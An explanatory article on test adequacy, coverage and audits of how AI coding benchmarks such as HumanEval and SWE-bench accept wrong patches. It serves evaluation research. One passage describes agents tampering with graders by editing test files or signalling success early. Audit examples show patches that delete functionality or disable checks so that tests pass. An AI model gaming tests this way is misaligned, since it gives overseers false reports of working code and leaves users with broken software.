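# Test adequacy and mutation testing for grading AI-written code

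## What it means for a program to pass its tests

Test adequacy means that a set of tests is thorough enough for its purpose. Software engineers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly to decide when they could stop testing their own programs. It now also matters for grading AI systems that write code. Graders usually run tests on the code a system produces and count whatever passes as correct, and the scores that rank coding models are based on that count. If the tests are weak, wrong programs can be counted as correct, and readers can't tell this from the score. Engineers can check a set of tests by, for example, measuring how much of a program the tests run, or by planting small faults in a correct program and seeing whether any test fails, which is known as mutation testing.

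### Tests, oracles and the two errors of a grader

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected one. A test suite is the set of tests used to decide whether to accept a program. Inputs are easy to produce in bulk, but expected outcomes are harder because they need a source, which testers call the oracle. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 earlier works on judging code changes, lists the usual oracles: an assertion already in the code, a new test written from the requirement, a reference implementation, or a human reviewer.

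A solution is plausible if it passes a given test suite, and correct if it does what the specification requires on every valid input. A grader can observe plausibility by running the suite, but a program that is plausible under one suite may fail a larger one. Testing usually can't establish correctness because there are far too many valid inputs to try.

A grader that treats plausible solutions as correct makes a false acceptance when a wrong solution passes and a false rejection when a correct solution fails. Some authors call these false positives and false negatives. Since a program has to pass every test, adding a test can shrink the set of programs that a suite accepts but can't enlarge it. False acceptances may fall as a result, but false rejections can only stay level or rise.

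### How HumanEval grades a function

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that became one of the most popular code benchmarks. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a short English description, often with examples, and the model writes the rest. Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared the text of a model's program with that of a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same thing, and they found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs equivalent to the reference. They ran tests instead, and noted that human developers judge code the same way.

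The grading script joins the problem, the model's answer and the tests into one program and runs it under a time limit. Most of the tests are assertions, statements that raise an error if a comparison is false. The answer passes if the program finishes in time without an error, so a single failed assertion makes it fail.

Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, counted an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. Task 34, which asks for the sorted unique elements of a list, has only one test. The problem description already includes that test as an example, so a function that ignored its input and always returned the example's output would pass.

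The oracles also vary. Most assertions write out the expected value. In task 38, where the model has to write a decoder, the tests encode random strings and check that the decoder restores them. The opening assertions in task 33 mistakenly compare the output of the model's own `sort_third` function with the output of that same function, so any answer that runs and gives the same result twice passes them. Later assertions in the task do write out the expected list.

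HumanEval's headline figure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes the tests. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each task, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n all fail. The count c includes false acceptances, and their effect on the score grows with k. Suppose only one of 200 samples passes, and it is wrong. The task's true score is zero for every k, but its pass@1 is 0.005 and its pass@100 is 0.5.

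### A wrong answer that passes: HumanEval task 58

Task 58 in HumanEval is to write a function, `common`, that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. HumanEval checks each solution with four tests.

| First list | Second list | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5] | [5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121] | [1, 5, 653] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] |
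| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] |

The first two also appear as examples in the problem description, so the model has half the suite in front of it before it writes a line. Liu and colleagues print a wrong answer by ChatGPT. Rewritten more briefly, with the same steps in the same order, it comes to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = set(l1) & set(l2)
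    in_order = sorted(shared)
    return list(set(in_order))
```

The function finds the shared elements, sorts them, and turns the sorted list back into a set in its last line. Python sets are unordered, so the sorting is wasted. HumanEval's reference solution collects the elements in a set first and sorts them last.

All four tests pass anyway, because of how Python happens to store small sets. CPython, the standard implementation, gives a new set eight slots and puts a small non-negative integer in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8, if that slot is free. It reads the set back in slot order, so 2, 3 and 4 come out sorted. In the first test, 1 goes in slot 1 and 5 in slot 5. The number 653 also has a remainder of 5, but slot 5 is taken, so CPython puts it in slot 6 and it still comes out last.

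Liu and colleagues exposed the fault with a test that uses [6, 8, 1] as both lists, one of many they added to build a stricter benchmark, HumanEval+. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it goes in the first slot and the function returns [8, 1, 6]. Three of the original tests have an 8 in the first list, but none has one in the second, so 8 never reaches the result. If the second test had used [3, 2, 8] as its second list, ChatGPT's function would have returned [8, 2, 3] and failed.

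*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) includes another wrong answer to the same task as an example of code that ignores part of its specification. It returns `list(set(l1) & set(l2))` without sorting the result. It also passes the four tests, again only because of how Python happens to store the set's elements. The task description requires sorting, but the test suite doesn't reliably check for it.

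### Why no finite suite settles the matter

More tests would have caught both programs. *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, gives the best-known answer to the question of how many would be enough. Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers, which has 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore samples a negligible fraction of the inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs" but never their absence.

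Dijkstra concluded that nobody can demonstrate a program's correctness while treating it as a black box. In *Structured programming*, he argued that a proof of correctness should depend on the program's text alone. Most later work on adequacy still relied on testing, but used the program's structure to judge the tests.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them is reliable and valid. Zhu, Hall and May define these conditions in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is reliable if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy the rule or fails them all. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals the error.

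To prove the theorem, suppose that a program passes one test set chosen by a reliable and valid rule but still contains an error. Some other set that satisfies the rule must reveal the error, because the rule is valid. But the program must also pass that set, because the rule is reliable. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

Such a rule is hard to find, as ChatGPT's answer to task 58 shows. Under the rule "run every statement", the inputs [5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2] and [6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1] both qualify, but the function passes on the first and fails on the second. The rule is therefore valid for this program but unreliable. The rule "use only lists of whole numbers from 0 to 7" is reliable because every such test passes, but it is not valid because none of those tests reveals the error.

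Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any program, every rule has at least one of the two properties. If no test set that satisfies the rule reveals an error, they all give the same result. A tester who does not know what the errors are cannot tell which property is missing.

Howden showed in 1976 that no procedure can take any program and its specification and return a finite test set that is sure to reveal every error. If one existed, running its tests would decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, and the theory of computation rules out any general method for deciding that.

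According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then gave up on ideal rules and looked for usable approximations, now called adequacy criteria. A criterion takes a program, a specification and a test set, and returns either a yes or no (enough testing, or not enough) or a degree between 0 and 1. For example, requiring every branch to run gives a yes or no, while measuring the percentage of branches run gives a degree. Meeting either kind of criterion doesn't prove that the program is correct. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of software that passes remained unclear. How well the common criteria predict the detection of real faults is still an empirical question.

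### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Unlike HumanEval's tests, those in SWE-bench were not originally written for a benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled its 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The developers' own patch, the "gold patch", is the reference solution.

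Jimenez and colleagues ran the pull request's tests before and after applying the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it, and they check whether a model's patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, and they check that the model's patch has not broken something else. The grader applies the model's patch, runs both groups, and marks the task resolved only if every test passes. The model cannot see the tests and has only the issue and the old code to work from, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

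A typical SWE-bench task runs many more tests than a HumanEval problem, but most of them check that the patch preserves existing behaviour, not that it fixes the issue. The median task has 51 of these tests, and the codebases average 438,000 lines. Every task also has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more. In the other 60%, a wrong fix is marked "resolved" if it passes a single fail-to-pass test and the tests of existing behaviour.

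### Solutions that nobody foresaw

A developer who adds a test to a pull request writes it for one specific change. The developer knows how the fix works and other people on the project can read it, so the test only has to confirm the fix and warn if someone breaks it later. When a benchmark reuses that test, the test has to separate right patches from wrong ones among everything that any model might submit. Jimenez and colleagues present models' freedom to find solutions that differ from the developers' as a strength of SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 differed in syntax from the developers' patches and some of those 45 made their change in a different place.

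A fail-to-pass test only distinguishes the program before the gold patch from the program after it. Wu and colleagues note that such a test may capture only one example of what the issue asks for, in which case a patch that handles little beyond that example will pass. The test may also depend on an incidental feature of the gold patch, so correct patches that lack that feature can fail.

OpenAI describes a case of the second kind from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint to read type hints. The developer's fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

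Hiding the tests does not fully prevent a model from relying on memory to pass them, and can conceal that reliance. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes, so a pass on that task partly measures memory.

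Agents also write their own tests, run them, revise the code, and may produce many candidates before settling on one. Wu and colleagues observe that each extra candidate is another chance to find a correct patch, but also another chance to find a wrong one that passes the tests. A system that tries hundreds of fixes is therefore much more likely to hit a gap in the test suite than a developer who tests only one.

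### Weak tests and tampering

A program can also be reported as passing without meeting its tests. An agent might edit the test files, or end the run with a success signal before the assertions execute. Wu and colleagues recall an older case from automated program repair, in which a system was patching the PHP interpreter and the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests. The reported result in such cases is false because the checks did not happen as the report implies.

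ChatGPT's answer to task 58 did not tamper with the tests. The four comparisons ran as written and came out equal, so "passed" was an accurate record. Tampering and missing test inputs need different remedies. To guard against tampering, engineers isolate the grader from the code it grades and log which tests ran. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox for HumanEval, a sealed environment that protects the host computer from harmful programs. A sandbox is worth having, but a function that returns [8, 1, 6] would still pass in even the most secure one, because none of the four tests has an input that exposes the fault.

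## Counting the wrong solutions that existing tests accept

A pass doesn't show whether the test suite is strong or weak. To find out, an auditor can look for wrong solutions among those the suite accepted. This requires evidence that the grader didn't use, which the auditor can get by running more of the project's tests, comparing each solution's behaviour with the reference solution's, asking people to judge each solution, or rereading the log of the original test run.

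### Early audits in automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem years before coding agents existed. Their systems edit a faulty program until it passes its tests. GenProg, an early example, searched through variants of a program, guided by their test results. In 2015 Qi, Long and colleagues re-ran archived patches that such systems had reported as successes. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, some patches failed when Qi's team checked for the intended results, and some of the original test scripts had checked only a weak proxy for the program's output. Other patches passed the tests but broke the program's functionality.

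Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) report in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that most of the plausible patches amounted to a single edit that deleted the functionality in question. Such a patch passes the tests whenever the failing test checks only that an error is gone and no other test uses the deleted code. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2015 audit by Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, who read 84 plausible patches for real Java bugs and judged only 11 correct.

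Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) checked patches with a second test suite instead of human readers. They gave repair systems one suite to work with, then ran the resulting patches on independently written tests that the systems had never used. A patch that passes the first suite but fails the second has overfitted to the tests that guided it. Stronger guiding suites led to better results on the held-out tests, at least for the small programs in the study. Trimming patches to the smallest edit that still passed didn't eliminate overfitting, and patches by novice human programmers overfitted too.

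These systems could run the tests that decided their success, but agents on SWE-bench can't, so Wang and colleagues warn that the older conclusions may not apply to them. Hiding the tests stops an agent from fitting its patch to them directly, but the tests can still omit inputs that would expose a wrong patch.

### Reading the patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the most direct audit of SWE-bench, covers one system, SWE-agent running on GPT-4, which led the benchmark's public ranking at the time. The results file listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as resolved. Aleithan and colleagues kept the 251 for which they could confirm from the logs that every test had passed. Three authors independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

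Aleithan and colleagues attributed 78 of the 251 passes, or 31.08%, to weak tests. They judged 32 of these patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, usually because the patch left out a case that the gold patch handles. The other nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. Another 82 patches solved issues whose text or comments already contained the solution, which is a defect in the task and doesn't make the patch wrong. They accepted the remaining 91 patches, including 15 that they considered more thorough than the developers' own.

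The paper's headline result is that the agent's score falls from 12.47% (286 of 2,294) to 3.97% (91 of 2,294), but weak tests account for less than half of that fall. Of the 195 patches removed, 35 had no confirming log, 82 had a leaked solution and 78 passed because the tests were weak. Removing only those 78 would leave a score of about 9.1%.

Reading patches can also produce wrong verdicts. A correct patch may change a different file from the gold patch, so the group of nine isn't reliable evidence of error. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect patch is also doubtful. The issue asked for a way to reverse an ordered set, which Django stores as a dictionary. Aleithan and colleagues object that the gold patch reverses the dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only its keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns its keys in reverse order, so if their description is right,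 both patches should give the same elements. An input on which the two patches gave different answers would have settled the matter, but the audit didn't require one.

Experienced readers disagree with each other too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 repair patches, with five judgements per patch. The five judgements agreed for only 118 patches. In another dataset, researchers had labelled 257 patches correct. Generated tests flagged 16 of these as doubtful, and a second look showed that ten had been mislabelled.

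Aleithan and colleagues repeated their audit on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published after 93 developers had screened SWE-bench for vague issues and unfair tests. They judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. The developers had mainly looked for tests that reject valid fixes, so their screening did little to catch tests that accept bad ones.

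### Running the rest of the project's tests

Wang and colleagues relied less on reading when they audited SWE-bench Verified. They collected all 877 passing patches from three agents: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from Learn-by-Interact and 265 from OpenHands.

Their first check used tests that the projects already had. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request, so it can miss a patch that breaks a feature tested in another file. Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the gold patch, and looked for tests that passed with the gold patch but failed with the agent's. To exclude flaky tests, whose results vary from run to run, they repeated the suspicious ones 20 times with the gold patch. They also ignored failures that were only about coding style, such as extra spaces at the end of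 a line.

This check exposed 68 wrong patches, 7.8% of the total. Without them, the three agents' scores drop by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One Django task was to encode session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. CodeStory's patch passed the official tests but failed an existing test of the function that decodes the older format, apparently because the function couldn't read what the patch had encoded.

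Wider testing requires little beyond computing time, and the verdicts are fairly easy to defend because the project's own developers wrote the tests. But the extra test files mostly check behaviour that existed before the issue, so they add little evidence on whether the new behaviour is right. They also miss faults in features that nobody tested.

### Comparing behaviour with the gold patch

For the second check, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Here the two programs are the repository with the agent's patch and the repository with the gold patch. PatchDiff works as follows:

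1. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the existing tests and traces the calls that lead from a test to code that either patch changed. The first function in each trace outside the test files becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. For each target, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and requests ten versions of a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other.
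4. If a generated test file doesn't separate the patches and contains tests that fail under both, the model gets two rounds to repair it.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. A test counts only if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user who had switched off automatic evaluation got an error about imaginary coordinates when creating an ordinary point. The developers' fix, the gold patch, corrected the faulty check. CodeStory's patch disabled the check whenever evaluation is off, which makes the user's example work but also allows points that do have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tries to create such a point, which correctly raises an error with the gold patch but not with CodeStory's.

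The two checks mostly flagged different patches. Both flagged the same 45, the wider developer tests alone flagged 23, and PatchDiff alone flagged 215. Neither flagged the other 594, but some of those may still be wrong, since PatchDiff may have missed an input that would have exposed a fault.

How much this kind of audit finds depends heavily on the test generator. Wang and colleagues tried two existing generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose Python version was recent enough. Neither tool found any differences from the reference, while PatchDiff found one for 56 of the patches. Much of the trouble was practical, as Pynguin often crashed and CoverUp had difficulty setting up environments such as the databases that Django needs. An auditor relying on either tool could have misleadingly reported that all 133 patches matched the reference.

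Differential testing also misses any mistake that the agent's patch shares with the reference gold patch, because their outputs agree.

### Judging the differences

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 flagged patches and judged each one against the issue, the repository and the test results. One author assessed the patches and discussed unclear cases with a second.

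They found 22 patches wrong. Eleven made the change requested in the issue but broke something else. Six fixed the problem for only some valid inputs, three added harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and two contained plain coding errors, such as catching an exception type that the code never defines.

Only four patches were clearly correct. In two, the gold patch had made an extra change unrelated to the issue, and in the other two, the generated test used invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

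That left 51 patches, two thirds of the sample, that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify. A task from the plotting library Matplotlib is typical. Saving a figure to a file raised an error because one component of the figure, its canvas, can't be saved. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas the gold patch keeps it accessible after loading. The issue's only requirement is that the error go away, so it doesn't determine which behaviour is right. Inspecting the patch more carefully wouldn't help, because somebody would first have to decide what the software should do.

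### From 77 patches to an estimate for the benchmark

Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches inflate the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. They assume that the whole group of 260 contains the same share of wrong patches as the sample, 22 out of 77, which gives about 74. Adding the 23 that only the wider tests had caught makes 97, or 11.0% of the 877. The agents had passed 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11.0% of 58.5 is 6.4. The paper's introduction and results section give 6.4, but the abstract gives 6.2, with no explanation for the difference.

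Most of the estimate comes from wrong patches that were identified directly rather than extrapolated. The wider tests exposed 68 wrong patches, and the inspection found 11 more that those tests had missed. These 79 patches alone account for 5.3 points. The extrapolation adds the other 18.

How the estimate treats unclear cases matters far more. It counts none of the 51 uncertain patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise the inflation to about 18 points. It also assumes that all 594 unflagged patches are correct. Readers can reasonably take 5 points of inflation as established for these three agents, but the paper gives no useful upper limit.

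### Checking that the grader read the log correctly

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench sometimes accepts patches that did not pass the official tests, contrary to what the audits above assume. The grader determines each test's result by searching the printed output of the test run, using a separate parser for each project that averages 23 lines of code.

In one Django task, the log entry for a test spans two lines. The first has the test's name, and the second has a developer's comment, "Regression for #9362", followed by "ok". The parser read only the line with the result, so it recorded the comment as the test's name. The benchmark's makers had used the same parser to compile the list of tests that a patch must pass, so the list contained the same mistake. In another Django task, the parser misread 55 tests.

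Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser, which changed the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset made up of bug fixes. They then regraded the patches that agents had submitted and found that 64 patches the benchmark had marked as passing on Lite were wrong, as were 79 on Verified. The subsets share some tasks, so these numbers shouldn't be added.

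More than half the tasks had a faulty list, but few verdicts changed. The 44 agents in the comparison had about 3,450 passes in total in their published Lite scores, and 64 is just under 2% of that. Yu and colleagues also wrote new tests for both subsets. These exposed more wrong patches and fit with other work on strengthening repository tests.

Rereading logs takes little effort, and it makes sense to do it before any other audit because a patch that failed an official test needs no further study. But a correct log shows only which tests ran and their results, so it can't be used to identify inputs the tests don't cover.

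### Security patches that only stop the crash

Weak tests are a particular problem for security fixes. A memory error report usually includes a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program. Many benchmarks run the patched program on that one input and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes, without checking what it does instead.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, measured how much this rule lets through. They gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities from 32 projects written in C and C++. To pass, a patch had to meet four conditions:

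- It stops the original crash and a collection of related ones. Shen and colleagues found the related inputs by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of inputs automatically.
- It causes no new memory errors on harmless inputs.
- On harmless inputs, the program ends with the same output as it does with the reference patch. Shen and colleagues call this the output state check.
- It passes the project's unit tests.

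On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the tasks but met all the conditions in only 45.3%. If a grader had checked only for the crash, nearly half the patches it accepted would have failed the fuller checks. The agents' ranking would also have been different. OpenHands running GPT-5 was fourth at stopping the crash and eighth on the full set of conditions.

When Shen and colleagues removed only the output state check, the average score rose by 8.1 points, to 53.4%. The increase ranged from 4.7 to 11.3 points across agents. The additional patches accepted without this check stopped all the related crashes and passed the unit tests, but they changed what the program does on ordinary input. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed the 18 patches by the coding agent Codex that failed only this check, and concluded that none properly fixed the vulnerability.

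One of the tasks involves assimp, a library that loads 3D models. Claude Code prevented a memory overflow by rewriting a loop with a new counter, but the loaded model then had the wrong number of faces. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup stopped a crash by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of repair in 2015.

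These rates are probably higher than for a typical mix of vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the proper fix lies outside the functions running at the moment of the crash. In such cases, guarding the place where the program crashes is usually the wrong repair. Even their full validation misses some faults. In a manual review, about 7% of the accepted patches by Codex and by another agent, Atlantis, left the underlying cause partly unfixed.

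Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap without selecting tasks in this way. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), they studied 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects, running the tests that each project's maintainers had added with the real fix. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time. In one case, the benchmark recorded a failure for a correct fix because the test the agent wrote with it clashed with the maintainers' test file.

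The password-manager company 1Password studied harder vulnerabilities, whose official fixes involve several files, functions or code paths. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches by two models for six recent vulnerabilities. Only 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without changing unrelated behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but did change unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both. These include the 2.3% of all patches that, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, fixed the original vulnerability but introduced another.

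A test that checked only whether the attack still worked would accept both the 26.0% and the 20.1%. Of the patches that closed the hole without opening another, about 44% changed the program's behaviour in ways they shouldn't have. More than a third were also fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. For Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, both models often tried to keep malicious input from reaching an unsafe evaluator by escaping certain characters in user input, which marks them to be read as plain text. The proper fix is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

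There are two reasons to be careful with the FLAWED figures. First, the researchers deliberately included prompts with wrong information about the vulnerability or how to fix it, and the share of clean fixes was 31% when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. Second, AI models did most of the grading. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the model that wrote each patch and the other model both graded it, using the official fix as the baseline. The researchers averaged the two grades and picked out disagreements for human review, so the same mistake by both models would not have triggered a review.

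### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three software projects reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

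Maintainers can be strict with human work too, so METR also had them review 47 of the original gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the passing patches. The models' average score was 24 points lower under the maintainers than under the automated grader.

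The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance too long or out of line with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons point to a false acceptance, since a poorly written patch that behaves correctly is still a correct solution. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the passing patches are wrong.

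METR charts the split between these reasons but doesn't print the numbers. The technology news site The Decoder reports that many rejections came from functional errors. METR's description suggests that the split varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

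In METR's study, the maintainers also estimated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. The unadjusted gap between the grader and the maintainers was 34.9 points, but it shrinks to 23.8 if patches more than 80% of the way there count as mergeable. This suggests that about a third of the unadjusted gap comes from patches that were nearly ready, though what they still lacked could be either behaviour or style.

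Maintainers know unwritten requirements that outside readers couldn't supply, so they are good judges of cases like the Matplotlib canvas. But they can still miss faults. METR's reviewers couldn't use the projects' usual automated checks, and they knew the patches had already passed tests.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

The table sets out what each study counted.

| Study | Solutions counted | Result | Basis for the verdict |
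|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 passing patches by one agent, full SWE-bench | 78 (31.1%) passed through weak tests | Authors read each patch |
| Wang and colleagues, wider tests | 877 passing patches by three agents, SWE-bench Verified | 68 (7.8%) wrong | The projects' other tests |
| Wang and colleagues, inspection | 77 of the 260 patches that differed from the gold patch | 22 (28.6%) wrong, 4 correct, 51 uncertain | Authors judged each difference |
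| Yu and colleagues | About 3,450 passes by 44 agents, SWE-bench Lite | 64 (1.9%) wrong | Corrected reading of test logs |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 vulnerabilities, each attempted by 11 agents | 83.1% stop the crash, 45.3% meet every condition | Fuzzing, output comparison and unit tests |
| *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* | 112 security bugs, newest model | About 90% stop the crash, about 61% pass maintainers' tests | Tests added with the real fix |
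| 1Password | 6,080 attempts at six vulnerabilities | 26.0% clean fixes | Two AI models, some human review |
| METR | 265 passing patches by five models, three projects | Roughly half not mergeable, after adjustment | Project maintainers |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. Wang and colleagues' 28.6% applies only to patches that PatchDiff had already flagged. If it applied to all 877 passing patches, about 251 of them would be wrong, more than twice the paper's estimate of 97. 1Password's figures cover all attempts, including many that any reasonable test would have rejected, so they don't measure false acceptance.

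The studies also define a bad patch differently. Wang and colleagues labelled a patch uncertain if the issue didn't specify the required behaviour, while METR's maintainers could reject a patch that worked perfectly.

The studies also aren't independent of one another. Several use the same SWE-bench tasks, and both Wang and colleagues' sample and Yu and colleagues' regrading include the OpenHands submission to SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed many of these audits together, declined to calculate an overall rate for similar reasons. Comparisons within a single study, such as Shen and colleagues' figure of 8.1 points for the output state check, are safer because the patches stay the same and only the check changes.

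## Measuring coverage: which code the tests run

Coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or other elements that the tests execute. The audits described so far need solutions that agents have already submitted, but measuring coverage takes only the tests and one program to run them on, so the makers of a benchmark can do it before anyone submits anything. A tool such as coverage.py, which is widely used for Python, records each line as it runs and lists the lines that never ran.

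### Statements, branches and paths

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that run at least once. Most tools count lines instead, which comes to nearly the same thing. Branch coverage looks at decisions, the true-or-false expressions that an `if` or a `while` depends on, and counts how many of their outcomes the tests produce. Full statement coverage can still miss a branch, as in this function, which should return the first letter of a name as a capital, or an empty string if the name is empty:

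```python
def initial(name):
    if name:
        letter = name[0]
    return letter.upper()
```

The single test `initial("ada") == "A"` runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the decision is never false, so branch coverage is 50%. With an empty name, the function skips the assignment, and Python raises an error because `letter` has no value. Full branch coverage would require a test with an empty name, which would expose the fault.

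Path coverage counts complete routes through the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, published by NASA, use a fragment that looks like this in Python:

```python
if x > 1 and y == 0:
    z = z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1:
    z = z + 1
```

The input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 makes both decisions true and runs every statement. Adding x = 1, y = 1, z = 1, which makes both decisions false, brings branch coverage to 100%. But these tests take only two of the fragment's four paths, because either decision can also be true while the other is false. Ten such decisions in a row can give 1,024 paths, and a loop with no fixed limit gives infinitely many, so tests usually can't cover every path.

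Full path coverage guarantees full branch coverage, which in turn guarantees full statement coverage, provided that the tests call the function. None of the three depends on why a decision came out true or false, so the suite can cover every branch and still miss a basic error of logic. Suppose the programmer typed `or` instead of `and` in the first line. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that the first input wouldn't reveal the mistake. The second wouldn't either, because it makes both parts of the first decision false.

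### Inside a decision: the aviation criteria

Stricter criteria are based on the separate conditions in a decision, such as `x > 1` and `y == 0`. The table applies them to the decision "A or B", using test sets from Hayhurst and colleagues. TF means A is true and B is false. The last column gives a wrong decision that those tests would not distinguish from "A or B".

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Tests for "A or B" | Wrong decision they miss |
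|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (branch) coverage | Make the decision true and false | TF, FF | A |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT | Always true |
| Condition/decision coverage | Do both of the above | TT, FF | A and B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition affects the outcome independently | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both |
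| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

Neither decision coverage nor condition coverage includes the other. For the decision "A or B", the tests TF and FF achieve decision coverage but never make B true, while TF and FT achieve condition coverage but never make the decision false. Condition/decision coverage includes both, and MC/DC includes condition/decision coverage. Multiple condition coverage normally includes MC/DC too, but some expressions contain a condition that can never change the outcome by itself, so no tests can achieve MC/DC for them.

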